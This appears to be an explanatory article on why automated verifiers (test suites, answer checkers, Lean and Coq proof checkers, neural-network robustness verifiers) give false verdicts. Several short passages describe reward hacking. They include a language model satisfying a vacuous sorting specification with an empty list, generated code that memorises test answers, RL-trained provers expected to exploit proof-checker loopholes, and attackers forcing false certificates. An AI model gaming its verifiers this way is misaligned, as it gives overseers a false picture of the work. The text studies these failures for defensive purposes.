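# Errors of Automated Verifiers from Modelling Assumptions, Incomplete Specifications and Distribution Shift

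## What a verifier checks and what counts as an error

An automated verifier is a program or model that takes a candidate (an answer, a piece of code, a proof, a neural network) and returns "accept", "reject" or no verdict. Software teams run verifiers before they release code. AI developers use them to score and train language models. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model receives a reward for each output that a verifier accepts. A false positive is the acceptance of a candidate that lacks the property wanted by the people who commissioned the verifier, and a false negative is the rejection of a candidate that has it.

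The simplest verifier in wide use is the unit test, which runs a piece of code on a fixed input and compares the result with a value the programmer wrote down. For example, a test might check that sorting [3, 1, 2] gives [1, 2, 3]. A test suite is a collection of such tests and accepts any code that passes all of them, including code that fails only on other inputs. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, cites an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. On 28.5% of the sampled tasks, an attacking program found a patch that was known to be wrong and still passed the tests.

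An answer checker compares a mathematical answer with a key. According to *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026), the program extracts a piece of text from the response, normalises it and tests whether it is equivalent to the key, and each step is a design decision that can fail. If the test compares characters, for example, "0.5" fails against the key "1/2".

A proof checker, such as the kernel of Lean, checks whether each step of a formal proof follows by the rules of a logic. Lean is a language for writing mathematics in a form that a computer can check. If the kernel accepts a proof, the proof establishes the formal statement, but Gupta and Joshi stress that acceptance does not show whether that statement encodes the problem its author had in mind.

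The fourth kind is a language model that judges a response, with or without a reference answer. Such a judge can recognise a paraphrase that a character-by-character comparison would miss. It can also fail in ways that are hard to foresee. For example, some judges have approved a response that consisted of a single colon.

For all four, the same verdict on the same candidate can be right or wrong depending on what people wanted. Accepting a response that reaches the correct number through an invalid argument is right if the aim was a correct number, but Gupta and Joshi point out that it is a false positive if the aim was valid reasoning. The answer grader in *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026) serves the first aim, so it scores only the final answer and marks a wrong one incorrect even if the response contains a correct argument elsewhere.

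### The chain from intention to verdict

Requirements engineers, who study what software is for before anyone writes it, had worked out much of the relevant theory by the late 1990s. Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson, whose definitions appear in the University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, sort statements by grammatical mood. A requirement is a wish about the world. A domain assumption is a statement about the world that is true or false whether or not anyone builds the machine. A specification is also a wish, but a restricted one. In *The meaning of requirements*, Jackson (1997) describes it as enough information to build the machine without knowing anything more about its surroundings.

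*What are requirements?* (Easterbrook, 2004) gives the example of a building that only authorised people should enter. A computer cannot sense authorisation, but it can sense a password, so the specification is to unlock the door when someone types a valid one. This secures the requirement only if authorised people remember their passwords and keep them secret. That assumption may hold well enough in an office. In a care home where residents share passwords because they cannot remember them, the same software still meets its specification, but the building is not secure.

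A verifier sits in a similar chain, with a few more links:

1. the intended property, which is what the commissioners want to be true of an accepted candidate;
2. the specification, which is the written-down property that the verifier tests (a formal statement, a set of tests, a reference answer, a rubric);
3. the model of the system and its surroundings, for instance exact arithmetic standing in for a computer's rounded arithmetic;
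4. the checking program;
5. the verdict;
6. use, when people rely on the accepted candidate in new situations and send the verifier new candidates.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) divides the problem in much the same way for AI systems. It calls for a safety specification, a world model and a verifier, and the verifier's proof is explicitly relative to the specification and the world model.

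The three causes of error arise at different points in this chain. An incomplete specification is a gap between links 1 and 2. Usually the written property leaves something out, but it may also require something nobody wanted. A wrong modelling assumption is a gap between link 3 and the real system. Distribution shift enters at link 6, when the verifier receives inputs that differ from those on which people built or measured it. Dalrymple and colleagues observe that any evaluation by testing relies on the test inputs being similar enough to later ones. In their example, a self-driving car has covered a million miles safely, but human drivers may then get used to such cars and drive more aggressively around them, which would invalidate the safety estimate.

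The checking program can also have a bug. The "trusted computing base" is all the unverified components that must work correctly for a verified result to hold, and the belief that they work is another modelling assumption.

The causes overlap, because shift often produces errors by making an old assumption false. The care home case could go under either heading. A workable rule is to count a false assumption as a modelling error if it was already false when people built the verifier, and as shift if it became false later.

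### Six ways to misjudge a sorting function

Suppose a company wants a function that sorts lists. The full specification requires that, for every input list, the output is a permutation of the input and is in increasing order. *Certification of Bilateral Patience Sort in Theorema and Rocq* (2026) uses this specification in computer-assisted proofs that sorting algorithms are correct. The company instead writes a test suite that checks the function's output on twenty lists.

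If the specification requires only that the output be in order, a function that always returns an empty list will pass all twenty tests, because an empty list is in order. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), on programs that come with machine-checked proofs, shows a similar failure in a real formal specification, which was meant to require sorting a list and removing duplicates. It required that the output be sorted, and that any x be in the output exactly when x is in the input and occurs once in the output. If the output is empty, both sides of "exactly when" are false for every x, so the condition holds. A language model returned the empty list and proved that it met the specification.

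The same link can produce a false negative. Suppose the lists hold customer records sorted by age, and the suite compares each output with a stored one. Two customers are both 40, and the company does not care which comes first. A correct function still fails if it puts them in a different order from the stored output. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), which tests how well language models write formal specifications, found both faults. For a problem that asked for the best rectangle, one model's specification checked that the rectangle was feasible but not that it was the best. On another problem, a model wrote such an elaborate condition on the output that correct solutions failed it.

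Errors can also come from the verifier's model of the device. Suppose the test machine stores whole numbers in 64 bits and the deployed device stores them in 32. A candidate function compares two numbers by subtracting one from the other. This works on the test machine, even for the very large numbers in the suite. On the device, the subtraction overflows and turns a large positive difference into a negative number, so the function returns the list in the wrong order. This is a false positive, even though the specification is correct and the lists have not changed. A false negative can occur if the suite treats any function that has returned nothing after one second as stuck in an endless loop. If the test machine is busy and a correct function takes 1.2 seconds, the suite rejects it.

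The last source of error is distribution shift. The twenty test lists may catch nearly all the sorting mistakes that human programmers usually make. Then the company begins to submit functions from a code generator that has had access to the tests. One function is a lookup table of the twenty right answers, so it passes but can't sort any other list. Another sorts correctly but returns a tuple, whereas every earlier candidate returned a list. In Python a tuple never equals a list, so the comparison fails, although the company would have accepted either. The data can also shift. A function that drops repeated values gives correct results while every list consists of distinct customer numbers, but fails on the first list with a repeat.

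### Soundness, completeness and a clash of conventions

A verifier is sound if everything it accepts satisfies the specification within the verifier's model, and complete if it accepts everything that satisfies the specification within that model. Bertrand Meyer notes in Communications of the ACM that either property is trivial to get alone, because a verifier that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete. By Rice's theorem, having both is impossible in general for interesting properties of programs. Meyer recommends keeping soundness and tolerating some incompleteness. Many formal tools therefore have a third possible output. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) lists "true", "false" and "unknown" as the outputs for verifiers of neural networks.

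A sound verifier can still produce false positives, because soundness concerns the specification and the model, not the intended property. *VeriContest* (2026), a benchmark of programming problems with formal proofs, includes an example in which the task was to find the first and last position of a number in a sorted array. Claude Opus 4.7 had to write both the specification and the program, and its only condition on the result was that it have length two. Verus, a tool that proves programs correct, verified the program. That verdict was correct for the specification, but a program that returned any two numbers would also have met the condition. The benchmark's separate checks on the specification caught the problem. GPT-5.5 wrote a much stronger specification for the same task, but Verus rejected its attempt because the accompanying proof had a gap.

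A sound verifier can also be wrong because its model differs from the system that runs. Szász and colleagues attacked neural network verifiers that were sound for networks computed with exact real numbers, and all of them could be made to give wrong results for the network as it runs on a machine with rounding.

Soundness gives a short list of possible causes when a proven system fails. Jaeger and Hardin (2009), in *A Few Remarks About Formal Development of Secure Systems*, argue that any attack on a proven system has to contradict at least one hypothesis of the proof, so the list of hypotheses is a good guide for an attacker. They also warn that formal comparison of a program with its specification treats the program as a black box. Two sorting functions with the same outputs count as equal even if one takes a thousand times as long, so a company that cares about speed has to specify it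 separately.

Here "positive" always means "accepted". For people who build bug-finding tools, a positive is an alarm, and a "false positive" is a false alarm about good code, which is a false negative here. Meyer's article in Communications of the ACM shows how easily the meaning reverses. Suppose an analyser wrongly reports that a line of code can never run. If it is a style checker, this is a false alarm and a nuisance. If it is part of a compiler that deletes unreachable code, the same mistake removes a line the program needs, and the analyser is unsound. Meyer would drop terms such as "true positive" and "false negative" from program analysis altogether. He also uses "precision" to mean the share of alarms that are real, whereas here it means the share of accepted candidates that are good.

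### Error rates and the value of an acceptance

The false-positive rate is the share of bad candidates that the verifier accepts, and the false-negative rate is the share of good candidates that it rejects. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the terms this way and keeps the two rates separate because they can differ.

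The false-positive and false-negative rates both depend on how one counts inputs without a verdict. The verdict rate is the share of inputs on which the verifier returns a verdict instead of crashing, timing out or abstaining. If a crash counts as a rejection, a checker that crashes on every input has a false-positive rate of zero. Xin ran several answer checkers on correct answers that had been rewritten without changing their mathematical meaning. One checker returned a verdict on 87.3% of them and accepted every answer it judged. Another judged all of its inputs and accepted 95.2%. If crashes count as rejections, the first has a false-negative rate of 12.7% and the second 4.8%. If only verdicts count, the first has the lower rate, at 0% against 4.8%.

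People who rely on a verifier usually want to know how likely an accepted candidate is to be good. This probability, called precision, depends on both of the verifier's error rates and on the share of candidates that are good. If 100 of 1,000 candidates are good, a verifier with a false-negative rate of 10% and a false-positive rate of 5% would accept about 90 good candidates and 45 bad ones, so its precision would be about 67%.

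| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Bad | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

The verifier stops 95% of the bad candidates, and still a third of what it accepts (45 of 135) is wrong, because there were nine bad candidates for every good one. In general, let s be the share of good candidates, FNR the false-negative rate and FPR the false-positive rate. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) gives the accepted share as the sum of accepted good and accepted bad candidates, s(1 − FNR) + (1 − s)FPR, and precision follows by division:

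precision = s(1 − FNR) / [s(1 − FNR) + (1 − s)FPR]

With the same two error rates, precision is about 95% when half the candidates are good and about 15% when 1% are. To reach 95% precision when 10% are good, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.5%.

Precision depends on the share of valid cases, which matters when reading published figures because many audits use equal numbers of valid and invalid cases. *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) checked its verifier against human judgments on 100 valid and 100 invalid cases and found two false accepts and two false rejects, terms it uses to avoid the ambiguity of "positive". Precision on that set is 98%. If both error rates stayed at 2% in a pool where one candidate in ten was valid, precision would be about 84%.

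Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, has the same dependence and can be high even for a useless verifier. It is 94.5% in the table, but a program that rejected all 1,000 candidates would score 90%. Youden's J avoids this weakness. It is one minus the false-positive rate minus the false-negative rate, or equivalently the chance that a good candidate is accepted minus the chance that a bad one is. J is 0.85 for the verifier in the table and 0 for the program that rejects everything. A perfect verifier scores 1, and a negative J means that the verifier accepts bad candidates at a higher rate than good ones. *Rate or Fate?* (2026), a study of RLVR with faulty verifiers, treats J as the verifier's net ability to tell good candidates from bad and recommends estimating it before spending much on training.

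J has its own limitation because it does not show how errors are split between wrong rejections and wrong acceptances. If the rates in the example are swapped, so that the verifier wrongly rejects 5% of good candidates and wrongly accepts 10% of bad ones, J is still 0.85. But the verifier now accepts 95 good candidates and 90 bad ones, so precision drops from 67% to 51%. Accuracy also falls, to 90.5%. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that such a swap leaves accuracy unchanged only when good and bad candidates are equally common.

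These figures are averages over candidates, and errors may cluster. Among candidates of equal quality, random errors occur regardless of the candidates' other features, while systematic errors depend on some such feature and recur whenever it does. This difference becomes decisive once a model trains against the verifier. The grader in *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* made three errors on several hundred constructed cases, and each time it had accepted an empty answer.

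## What a proof about software takes for granted

Unlike a test suite, a machine-checked proof can cover every input to a program. De Moura (2026), Lean's chief architect, therefore argues in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* that proof gives a guarantee, whereas testing gives confidence. But the guarantee applies to a mathematical description of the program, and the proof usually assumes that the several steps between that description and the program running on a server all work.

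*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang et al., 2017) describes these steps. One good example from the study is Verdi, a system that keeps copies of the same data on several servers. Its developers wrote the core of the server in Coq (now called Rocq), a language for programs and proofs. A program in Coq is a mathematical function, so people can prove theorems about it. The developers specified that the copies should look like a single server to a client, then constructed a proof, and Coq's kernel checked each step.

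The theorem holds for the function in Coq, which nobody runs directly. Coq translates it into the programming language OCaml, and the OCaml compiler turns the result into machine code. The server also has to read messages from the network and save data to disk, which a mathematical function cannot do, so the developers wrote more OCaml by hand. This connecting code, or "shim layer", is outside the proof, which contains only a description of how it should behave. The whole program then runs on an operating system and a processor.

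The theorem therefore holds for the running server only if the kernel checked the proof correctly, the translator and compiler preserved the function's meaning, the connecting code matches its description, and the operating system, network and hardware behave as the connecting code requires. All of this, along with the specification, belongs to the trusted computing base. The mathematics itself also contains simplifications, such as that a function in Coq never runs out of memory.

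### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

Fonseca and colleagues investigated which of these assumptions fail in practice. Besides Verdi, they studied IronFleet, which also keeps copies on several servers synchronized, and Chapar, a data store with a weaker guarantee called causal consistency, under which anyone who can see a reply can also see the message it answers. All three were research prototypes of 20,000 to 54,000 lines. The team read the code and documentation, identified assumptions and looked for ways each could be false. They also ran the systems with a fuzzer, a tool that feeds a program random or awkward inputs. Their fuzzer duplicated and reordered network packets, cut disk writes short and returned spurious errors from the operating system. When they found a bug in one system, they looked for it in the other two.

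They found 16 bugs. The developers confirmed every problem that the team reported, although they disputed whether one of them was a bug.

| Where the bug sat | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Connecting code, network messages | 5 | Chapar applied an update twice if the network duplicated a packet |
| Connecting code, disk | 3 | Verdi erased its saved state before the new one was safely on disk, so a crash in between lost data |
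| Connecting code, resource limits | 3 | A Verdi server crashed when the updates it had missed did not fit into its buffer |
| Specification | 2 | A check in a Chapar client tested a condition that was always true |
| Verification tools | 3 | The verifier reported success after a user had interrupted it |

Chapar's mishandling of duplicated packets comes from a typical modelling error. Suppose a user stores "NA" under some key and then replaces it with a request. A second user reads the request and stores a reply under another key. If the network then delivers the packet containing "NA" again, the server reapplies it, and a third user finds the reply but sees "NA" where the request should be. The proof was valid for the reliable network that the algorithm assumes, but the connecting code used UDP, which can lose and duplicate packets. Chapar's developers replied, correctly, that causal consistency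 holds if the network has the properties in their model. A real network may not have them, so the proof's acceptance was a false positive for anyone who ran Chapar on one.

Nine of the eleven bugs in the connecting code made servers crash or hang. The theorems about Verdi and Chapar covered only whether the servers' answers were right, and the developers had not set out to prove that the servers would keep running.

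One of the crashes began in code that Coq had generated from a verified recursive function. When one Verdi server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind, another server used the function to build a list of the missed requests and ran out of stack memory. The function was mathematically correct, but the proof did not limit how much memory the function could use.

The two specification bugs caused no wrong behaviour in the existing systems, but faulty versions would also have passed verification. IronFleet's server recognises a duplicate request and executes it only once, although the specification does not require this. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the feature by changing seven lines, and the program still verified. IronFleet's developers answered that they had known about the omission and that their definition of the guarantee did not cover duplicate requests. They added a comment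 to the code saying so.

The most alarming bug was in IronFleet's build tool, which ran the verifier and read its output only up to the first message it recognised. If the underlying prover crashed, the message about the crash came later, so the tool missed it and built the program as if the check had succeeded. A packaging mistake also prevented the prover from starting at all. Together, the two faults made the verifier accept any program, including one that asserted a falsehood.

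The team also spent more than eight months looking for mistakes in the verified protocols, the rules by which the servers coordinate, and found none. Such protocols are notoriously hard to implement. In a sample of 555 bugs reported over one year in four deployed systems without proofs, 12 were protocol bugs, with at least one in each system. Fonseca and colleagues decline to compare total bug counts because the unverified systems are much larger and have far more users, and because their bugs came from issue trackers, whereas the team searched the verified systems by hand.

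"An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems" explains the absence of protocol bugs by redundancy. A verified component violates its theorem only if a programmer makes a mistake and a fault in the specification or the verifier happens to hide it. In the unverified code that connects components, a programmer's mistake is enough to cause a bug. IronFleet fits this explanation, since it had the fewest unverified components of the three systems studied and no bugs in its connecting code.

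The team found all 16 bugs at the edge of the proof partly because of where they looked. They concentrated on the systems' own code and specifications, and excluded bugs in the operating system, the hardware and the core of the verifier.

### A verified compiler

If a proof has to assume that the compiler works, one remedy is to prove the compiler correct as well. CompCert, a compiler for most of the C language, has such a proof. The theorem states that if CompCert compiles a program successfully, and the program does nothing whose effect the C standard leaves undefined (such as reading past the end of an array), then the resulting assembly code has the same observable behaviour as the source. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) reviews the assumptions behind this theorem and the faults already found in them.

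The proof needs a formal definition of C, but the official standard is written in English. Monniaux and Boulmé found only minor discrepancies between the two. For example, when a program had two arrays with the same name, CompCert reserved three bytes instead of four because it measured the wrong array.

Errors in the output were more serious. The verified part of CompCert produces a data structure, and unverified code prints each instruction in it as assembly text. For some instructions that multiply and add in one step, this code printed the arguments in the wrong order. In CompCert-KVX, a version with extra optimisations and support for another processor, it printed "and" for "nand", the opposite operation. Both mistakes went unnoticed for a while because these instructions are rare. Unverified code also expands the command that copies a block of memory into processor instructions. A wrong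 test there could produce incorrect code on four processor architectures, and the code still assembled and linked without an error.

Another group of faults had done no harm yet. CompCert's formal model lists the processor registers that each compound instruction overwrites, and for several architectures the list was incomplete. As far as Monniaux and Boulmé could tell, CompCert never kept lasting data in the unlisted registers, so its output was correct. But a developer could have added a common optimisation that relies on one of these registers and proved it correct against the inaccurate model, and the compiler would then have generated wrong code.

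CompCert's proof also depends on Coq. Monniaux and Boulmé quote an estimate that people have found about one critical bug a year in Coq. They consider the danger to CompCert small, because its developers would have to run into such a bug by accident, in a way that escaped both inspection and testing. Monniaux and Boulmé also know of no bug in the translation from Coq to OCaml that has made CompCert miscompile a program.

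### What lean-zip's proof covers

De Moura thinks that cost has been the main obstacle to wider use of proofs, and that AI is removing it. His example is lean-zip. Kim Morrison, an engineer at the organisation that develops Lean, had Claude convert zlib, a C library for compressing data, into Lean. Claude wrote a readable version of the program, which passed zlib's existing test suite, and then stated and proved theorems about it. The main theorem, as de Moura published it in February 2026, is that compressing any data smaller than 1 GB, at any compression level, and then decompressing the result returns the original.

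De Moura calls the size limit an artefact of how Claude constructed the proof. A June slide from Lean (2026) shows a later version in which the caller chooses the limit.

This theorem would also hold for a program whose "compress" and "decompress" functions both returned their input unchanged, so on its own it does not show that lean-zip makes anything smaller or that other programs can read its output. Other theorems and zlib's tests are needed to establish those properties. The theorem also covers only data that lean-zip itself has compressed, not damaged or malicious files from elsewhere.

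*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, an April 2026 blog post by kirancodes, reports an attempt to break lean-zip. The blogger removed the theorems and documentation before giving the code to a Claude agent, so that the agent would not learn that the code came with proofs and give up early. Over about 19 hours, 16 fuzzers ran the program 105,823,818 times. They found no memory errors in the code written in Lean, but the search turned up two bugs.

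The more serious bug was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that manages memory for every compiled Lean program. To reserve space for an array, the runtime adds the size of a header to the requested size. If the request is close to the largest number that fits in a machine word, the sum wraps round to a small number and the runtime reserves too little space. The program then writes past the end of that space. The bug affected every version of Lean 4 up to that point, and a fix was pending when the post appeared.

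The other bug was in lean-zip's code for reading ZIP archives, and nobody had proved anything about that code. It allocated as much memory as the archive's header specified, without checking that number against the actual file size. A tiny file with an enormous size in its header therefore crashed the program. The standard unzip program does check.

Commenters on Hacker News objected that neither bug was in code that Lean had proved correct. One compared the post to claiming that a test suite had failed because it missed a bug in a file it did not cover. Another pointed out that the theorem would hold unchanged after the developers repaired the runtime. The blogger replied that users run the whole binary, and that the proof is little comfort to someone who loses money because of a bug in the runtime.

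The two sides disagree about what the candidate was. Lean's verdict was correct if the candidate was the pair of Lean functions, but if it was a compression tool, calling it verified was a false positive, because anyone who commissions such a tool wants it to survive a malformed file. De Moura's theorem has a precise scope, but his essay also contains the sentence "A proof cannot be gamed", which invites the broader reading.

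The 105 million runs are also weaker evidence for the value of the proofs than they seem. The tools mainly checked for crashes and memory errors, most of which Lean's type system and automatic memory management prevent whether or not anyone proves a theorem. The agent itself credited the type system. An earlier test of CompCert is more relevant because it checked for wrong output. A team led by Yang tested 11 compilers and, according to Fonseca and colleagues, found more than 325 bugs, including 11 in CompCert. As kirancodes notes, none of the 11 was in the verified optimisation passes.

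It can even be unclear which parts of a program have a proof. Symbolic Software (2026) described a case in libcrux, a cryptography library with machine-checked proofs. The build file included one encryption module among those whose proofs the tool should accept without checking, but the project's status file listed the module as fully verified. As a result, a mistake in the formal specification, present since August 2024, went unnoticed. Symbolic Software was in a public dispute with the library's developers, so this is one side's account.

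### Faults in the proof checker

The lean-zip theorem also depends on Lean's own checking. Lean has a small kernel and a much larger front end. The front end reads the user's text and runs "tactics", commands that search for a proof or build part of one. Because the kernel checks whatever the tactics produce, a bug in a tactic should not make Lean accept an invalid proof.

This protection fails if a proof never reaches the kernel. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes such a fault in Lean versions before 4.20.0. Users can leave a gap in a proof by writing "sorry", and Lean normally warns about it. One tactic could leave such a gap without triggering the warning, so Lean reported success although no theorem had passed the ordinary kernel check. At least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a language model trained to write Lean proofs,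 had this defect. As with IronFleet's build tool, the logic was sound and the error was in how the software reported the outcome.

Users can also enlarge the trusted computing base. Some statements are easiest to prove by computation, for example that a particular large number is prime, but the kernel computes slowly. The command `native_decide` instead compiles the computation and runs it as an ordinary program, and an axiom allows the kernel to accept the answer. The proof then depends on the entire compiler. Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that known compiler bugs have led to proofs of "False", a statement that should be unprovable and that implies every other statement. Coq has comparable fast evaluators, and Monniaux and Boulmé mention several critical bugs in them. For scoring provers, Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend using a patched version of Lean, checking the axioms on which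 each proof rests, and banning or tightly limiting `native_decide`.

A soundness bug in the kernel is worse because it lets the kernel accept a false proof even if everything around it works. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* points out that such bugs have turned up in Isabelle and many other proof assistants. Lean's developers distinguish bugs that only a malicious metaprogram can exploit from bugs that persist when someone exports the proof and checks it separately. A metaprogram is code that runs in the same process as the kernel while Lean processes a file, and it can construct its own definitions and proofs.

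Lean's developers fixed one of each in July 2026. Patrick Hulin, with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, found a bug that could be exploited only by a malicious metaprogram running in the kernel's own process. Such a program already had more direct ways to get a bad proof accepted, according to the release notes of 22 July (Lean, 2026). The bug did not affect comparator, the tool the developers recommend for checking possibly dishonest proofs.

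The bug fixed on 28 July did affect comparator, according to Lean (2026). It was a missing type check. In certain nested definitions, the kernel discarded an argument before checking that it was well formed. The bug became public through Ramana Kumar's AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers. De Moura calls it an implementation bug and says that Lean's underlying theory is intact, in an account quoted at length by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. His team pushed a fix one hour after receiving the report.

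The false disproof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker, because that version had an unrelated bug. The developers therefore advise anyone who must guard against malicious proofs to upgrade both nanoda and Lean.

The 21 August release notes from Lean (2026) list fixes for two more soundness bugs in the kernel. Nanoda had accepted a false proof based on one of them, and Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had reported the other after finding it with the company's internal models. The same release fixed a bug in the runtime. On a machine with enough memory, a counter could overflow and corrupt the official kernel's memory, which could lead to a proof of False. Because the official kernel uses the runtime, this bug weakens one objection to the lean-zip post. Several commenters had argued that a runtime bug does not threaten proofs because the runtime is not the kernel.

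In September the security firm Trail of Bits showed Lean 4.33.1 apparently accepting a meaningless proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) traces this to a bug in a low-level function for cutting up strings and states that it was not a kernel soundness bug. Lean's developers had already patched it in the first release candidate of version 4.34.0.

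How much these faults matter depends on who writes the proofs. In reassuring readers about Coq, Monniaux and Boulmé assume that nobody is trying to trigger a bug. That is reasonable when a team is proving its own compiler correct but not when an attacker writes the proofs, and Ammanamanchi and colleagues expect models trained by reinforcement learning to find and exploit any loophole that raises their reward.

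### Moving the boundary

There is good evidence, although from only a handful of systems, that proofs remove errors from the code they cover. It is less clear whether the remaining errors are concentrated at the boundary. Many are there, but the kernel bugs of 2026 were in the core of a checker, and people found them after they began searching there with strong AI models.

Boundary errors are fairly easy to look for. Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs in connecting code, specifications and auxiliary tools, which typically came to a few hundred lines. The team built tests for these parts alone, and the tests detected 13 of the bugs.

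Developers can also extend the proof to cover more of the system. Monniaux and Boulmé mention CakeML, a verified compiler that generates machine code directly, without a separate assembler. They also quote Gernot Heiser, who leads the design of the verified operating-system kernel seL4. He prefers to compile seL4 with the ordinary compiler gcc and then check that the machine code matches the source. He argues that CompCert would not complete the chain of proof because it uses a different logic from seL4's proofs and may make different assumptions about C.

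Heiser's objection also limits de Moura's claim that verified components fit together without new errors. De Moura makes that claim for components proved correct against a shared specification. Two teams using different tools may not share one, and if their definitions of C differ, the combined system can have an error even though both proofs are valid.

A proof that reaches the machine code still depends on a model of the processor. The KVX processor has an instruction that reads from memory and returns 0 if the address is invalid, and the developers of CompCert-KVX modelled it that way, following the manual. But CompCert treats any address outside a variable's reserved block as invalid, while the processor treats an address as invalid only if it is outside the much larger pages of memory that the program may use. The model therefore returned 0 for an address just past the end of a variable,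 where the real instruction could return whatever was stored there. The proofs succeeded despite this mismatch, and the developers later changed the result in the model to "undefined", which allows any value.

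## Neural network verifiers and the arithmetic of real machines

Verifiers for neural networks also depend on a model of the processor, and most of them assume that it calculates with exact real numbers. The property they usually prove is robustness. An image classifier computes a score for each label and returns the label with the highest score. It is robust at an image x, for a distance ε, if every image within ε of x gets the same label as x. With N for the network, the specification is:

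for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, the top-scoring label of N(x′) equals the top-scoring label of N(x).

The distance between two images may be the largest change to any single pixel or the Euclidean distance over all pixels. People want robustness because changes too slight to notice can make an ordinary classifier mislabel an image. Robustness doesn't require the label to be correct, so a network that labels an image of a 7 and all its neighbours as a 1 is robust at that image.

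### Interval bounds on a small layer

There are far too many images within ε to test one by one. The simplest alternative is to replace each number with an interval and push the intervals through the network. Suppose the input is (0.5, 0.2) and each coordinate may change by 0.1, so that x₁ lies in [0.4, 0.6] and x₂ in [0.1, 0.3]. A layer computes two values, and ReLU, a common activation function, replaces any negative result with zero:

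- h₁ = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂). The smallest value is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 and the largest is 1.2 − 0.1 = 1.1, so h₁ is in [0.5, 1.1].
- h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 0.6). Before ReLU the interval is [−0.1, 0.3], so h₂ is in [0, 0.3].

If h₁ is the score for "cat" and h₂ the score for "dog", "cat" leads by at least 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2, so the verifier accepts.

The true minimum lead is 0.4. The interval method gives 0.2 because it combines the lowest h₁, which needs x₁ = 0.4, with the highest h₂, which needs x₁ = 0.6. Adding a constant 0.3 to the "dog" score would lower the bound to −0.1, and the method would return no verdict, although "cat" would still always win by at least 0.1. Such a verifier is sound but incomplete. Complete verifiers avoid this problem by computing the exact answer, but they need much more computation.

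### Two sums that should be equal

Computers store most fractions and very large numbers in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds after each operation. Double precision keeps 53 binary digits, so just above 2^53 it can represent only every second whole number, and 2^53 + 1 is not one of them. Suppose the computer rounds downwards and works from left to right:

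- 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 gives 0, because the first step rounds back to 2^53.
- 2^53 − 2^53 + 1 gives 1.

In exact arithmetic both are 1. The usual setting, rounding to the nearest number, gives the same two results here.

A neural network's computation consists largely of long sums. A graphics processor splits each sum among many threads and then combines the partial sums, and the grouping depends on the chip and the software library. In some programs the grouping also depends on which thread finishes first, so the same network can give slightly different scores on two runs.

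A property proved over the real numbers can fail in floating-point arithmetic, even for a single activation function. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) use the example of SoftSign, x / (|x| + 1), which never decreases as x grows if computed exactly. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, SoftSign of 15 is 0.9375, but SoftSign of about 15.000003 is 0.93749994, so a proof over the real numbers that the function never decreases does not hold for the program.

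### Certificates that fail when the network runs

*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) was an early demonstration that rounding can invalidate a robustness proof in practice. Jia and Rinard trained robust networks on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) and checked them with MIPVerify, a complete verifier that does not model the rounding that occurs when a network runs.

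From each dataset they took 32 images that MIPVerify had certified. They dimmed each image until dimming it further by about a ten-millionth would lose the certificate. They then used MIPVerify to help find the neighbour on which the network came closest to changing its label. Finally, they made tiny random changes to that neighbour, staying within the permitted distance, until the running network gave a different label.

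They repeated this for five ways of computing the same network in PyTorch, a widely used software library, and found a false certificate in 82 of the 320 cases. The Winograd method, which is fast but has larger rounding errors, had false certificates in 32 of its 64 cases, while the least affected implementation had them in 8 of 64. Some attempts failed because MIPVerify ran out of time.

The 82 cases do not give an error rate for ordinary use, because Jia and Rinard deliberately moved every image to the edge of what MIPVerify would certify. Slack in the verifier also helps prevent false certificates. CROWN, an incomplete verifier, certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images and none of the dimmed ones. But when Jia and Rinard could also choose the network's weights, they made CROWN issue a false certificate for all five implementations. This attack is a realistic threat if a company uses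 a verifier to decide whether to accept a network from someone it doesn't trust.

### Theoretical and practical soundness

A verifier can guard against its own rounding errors by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up, but Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) show why its bounds may still exclude the deployed network's output. They call a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds, though computed in floating point, contain the output that exact arithmetic would give. It is practically sound if its bounds contain the output of the deployed network, with all its rounding, in an environment where the calculation may vary from run to run. They prove that interval analysis and its variants can be theoretically sound without being practically sound.

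The two sums above show how a deployed network's output can fall outside the verifier's bounds. If the verifier evaluates 2^53 − 2^53 + 1, its lower and upper bounds are both 1, the exact answer. If the network adds the same numbers in the other order, it returns 0.

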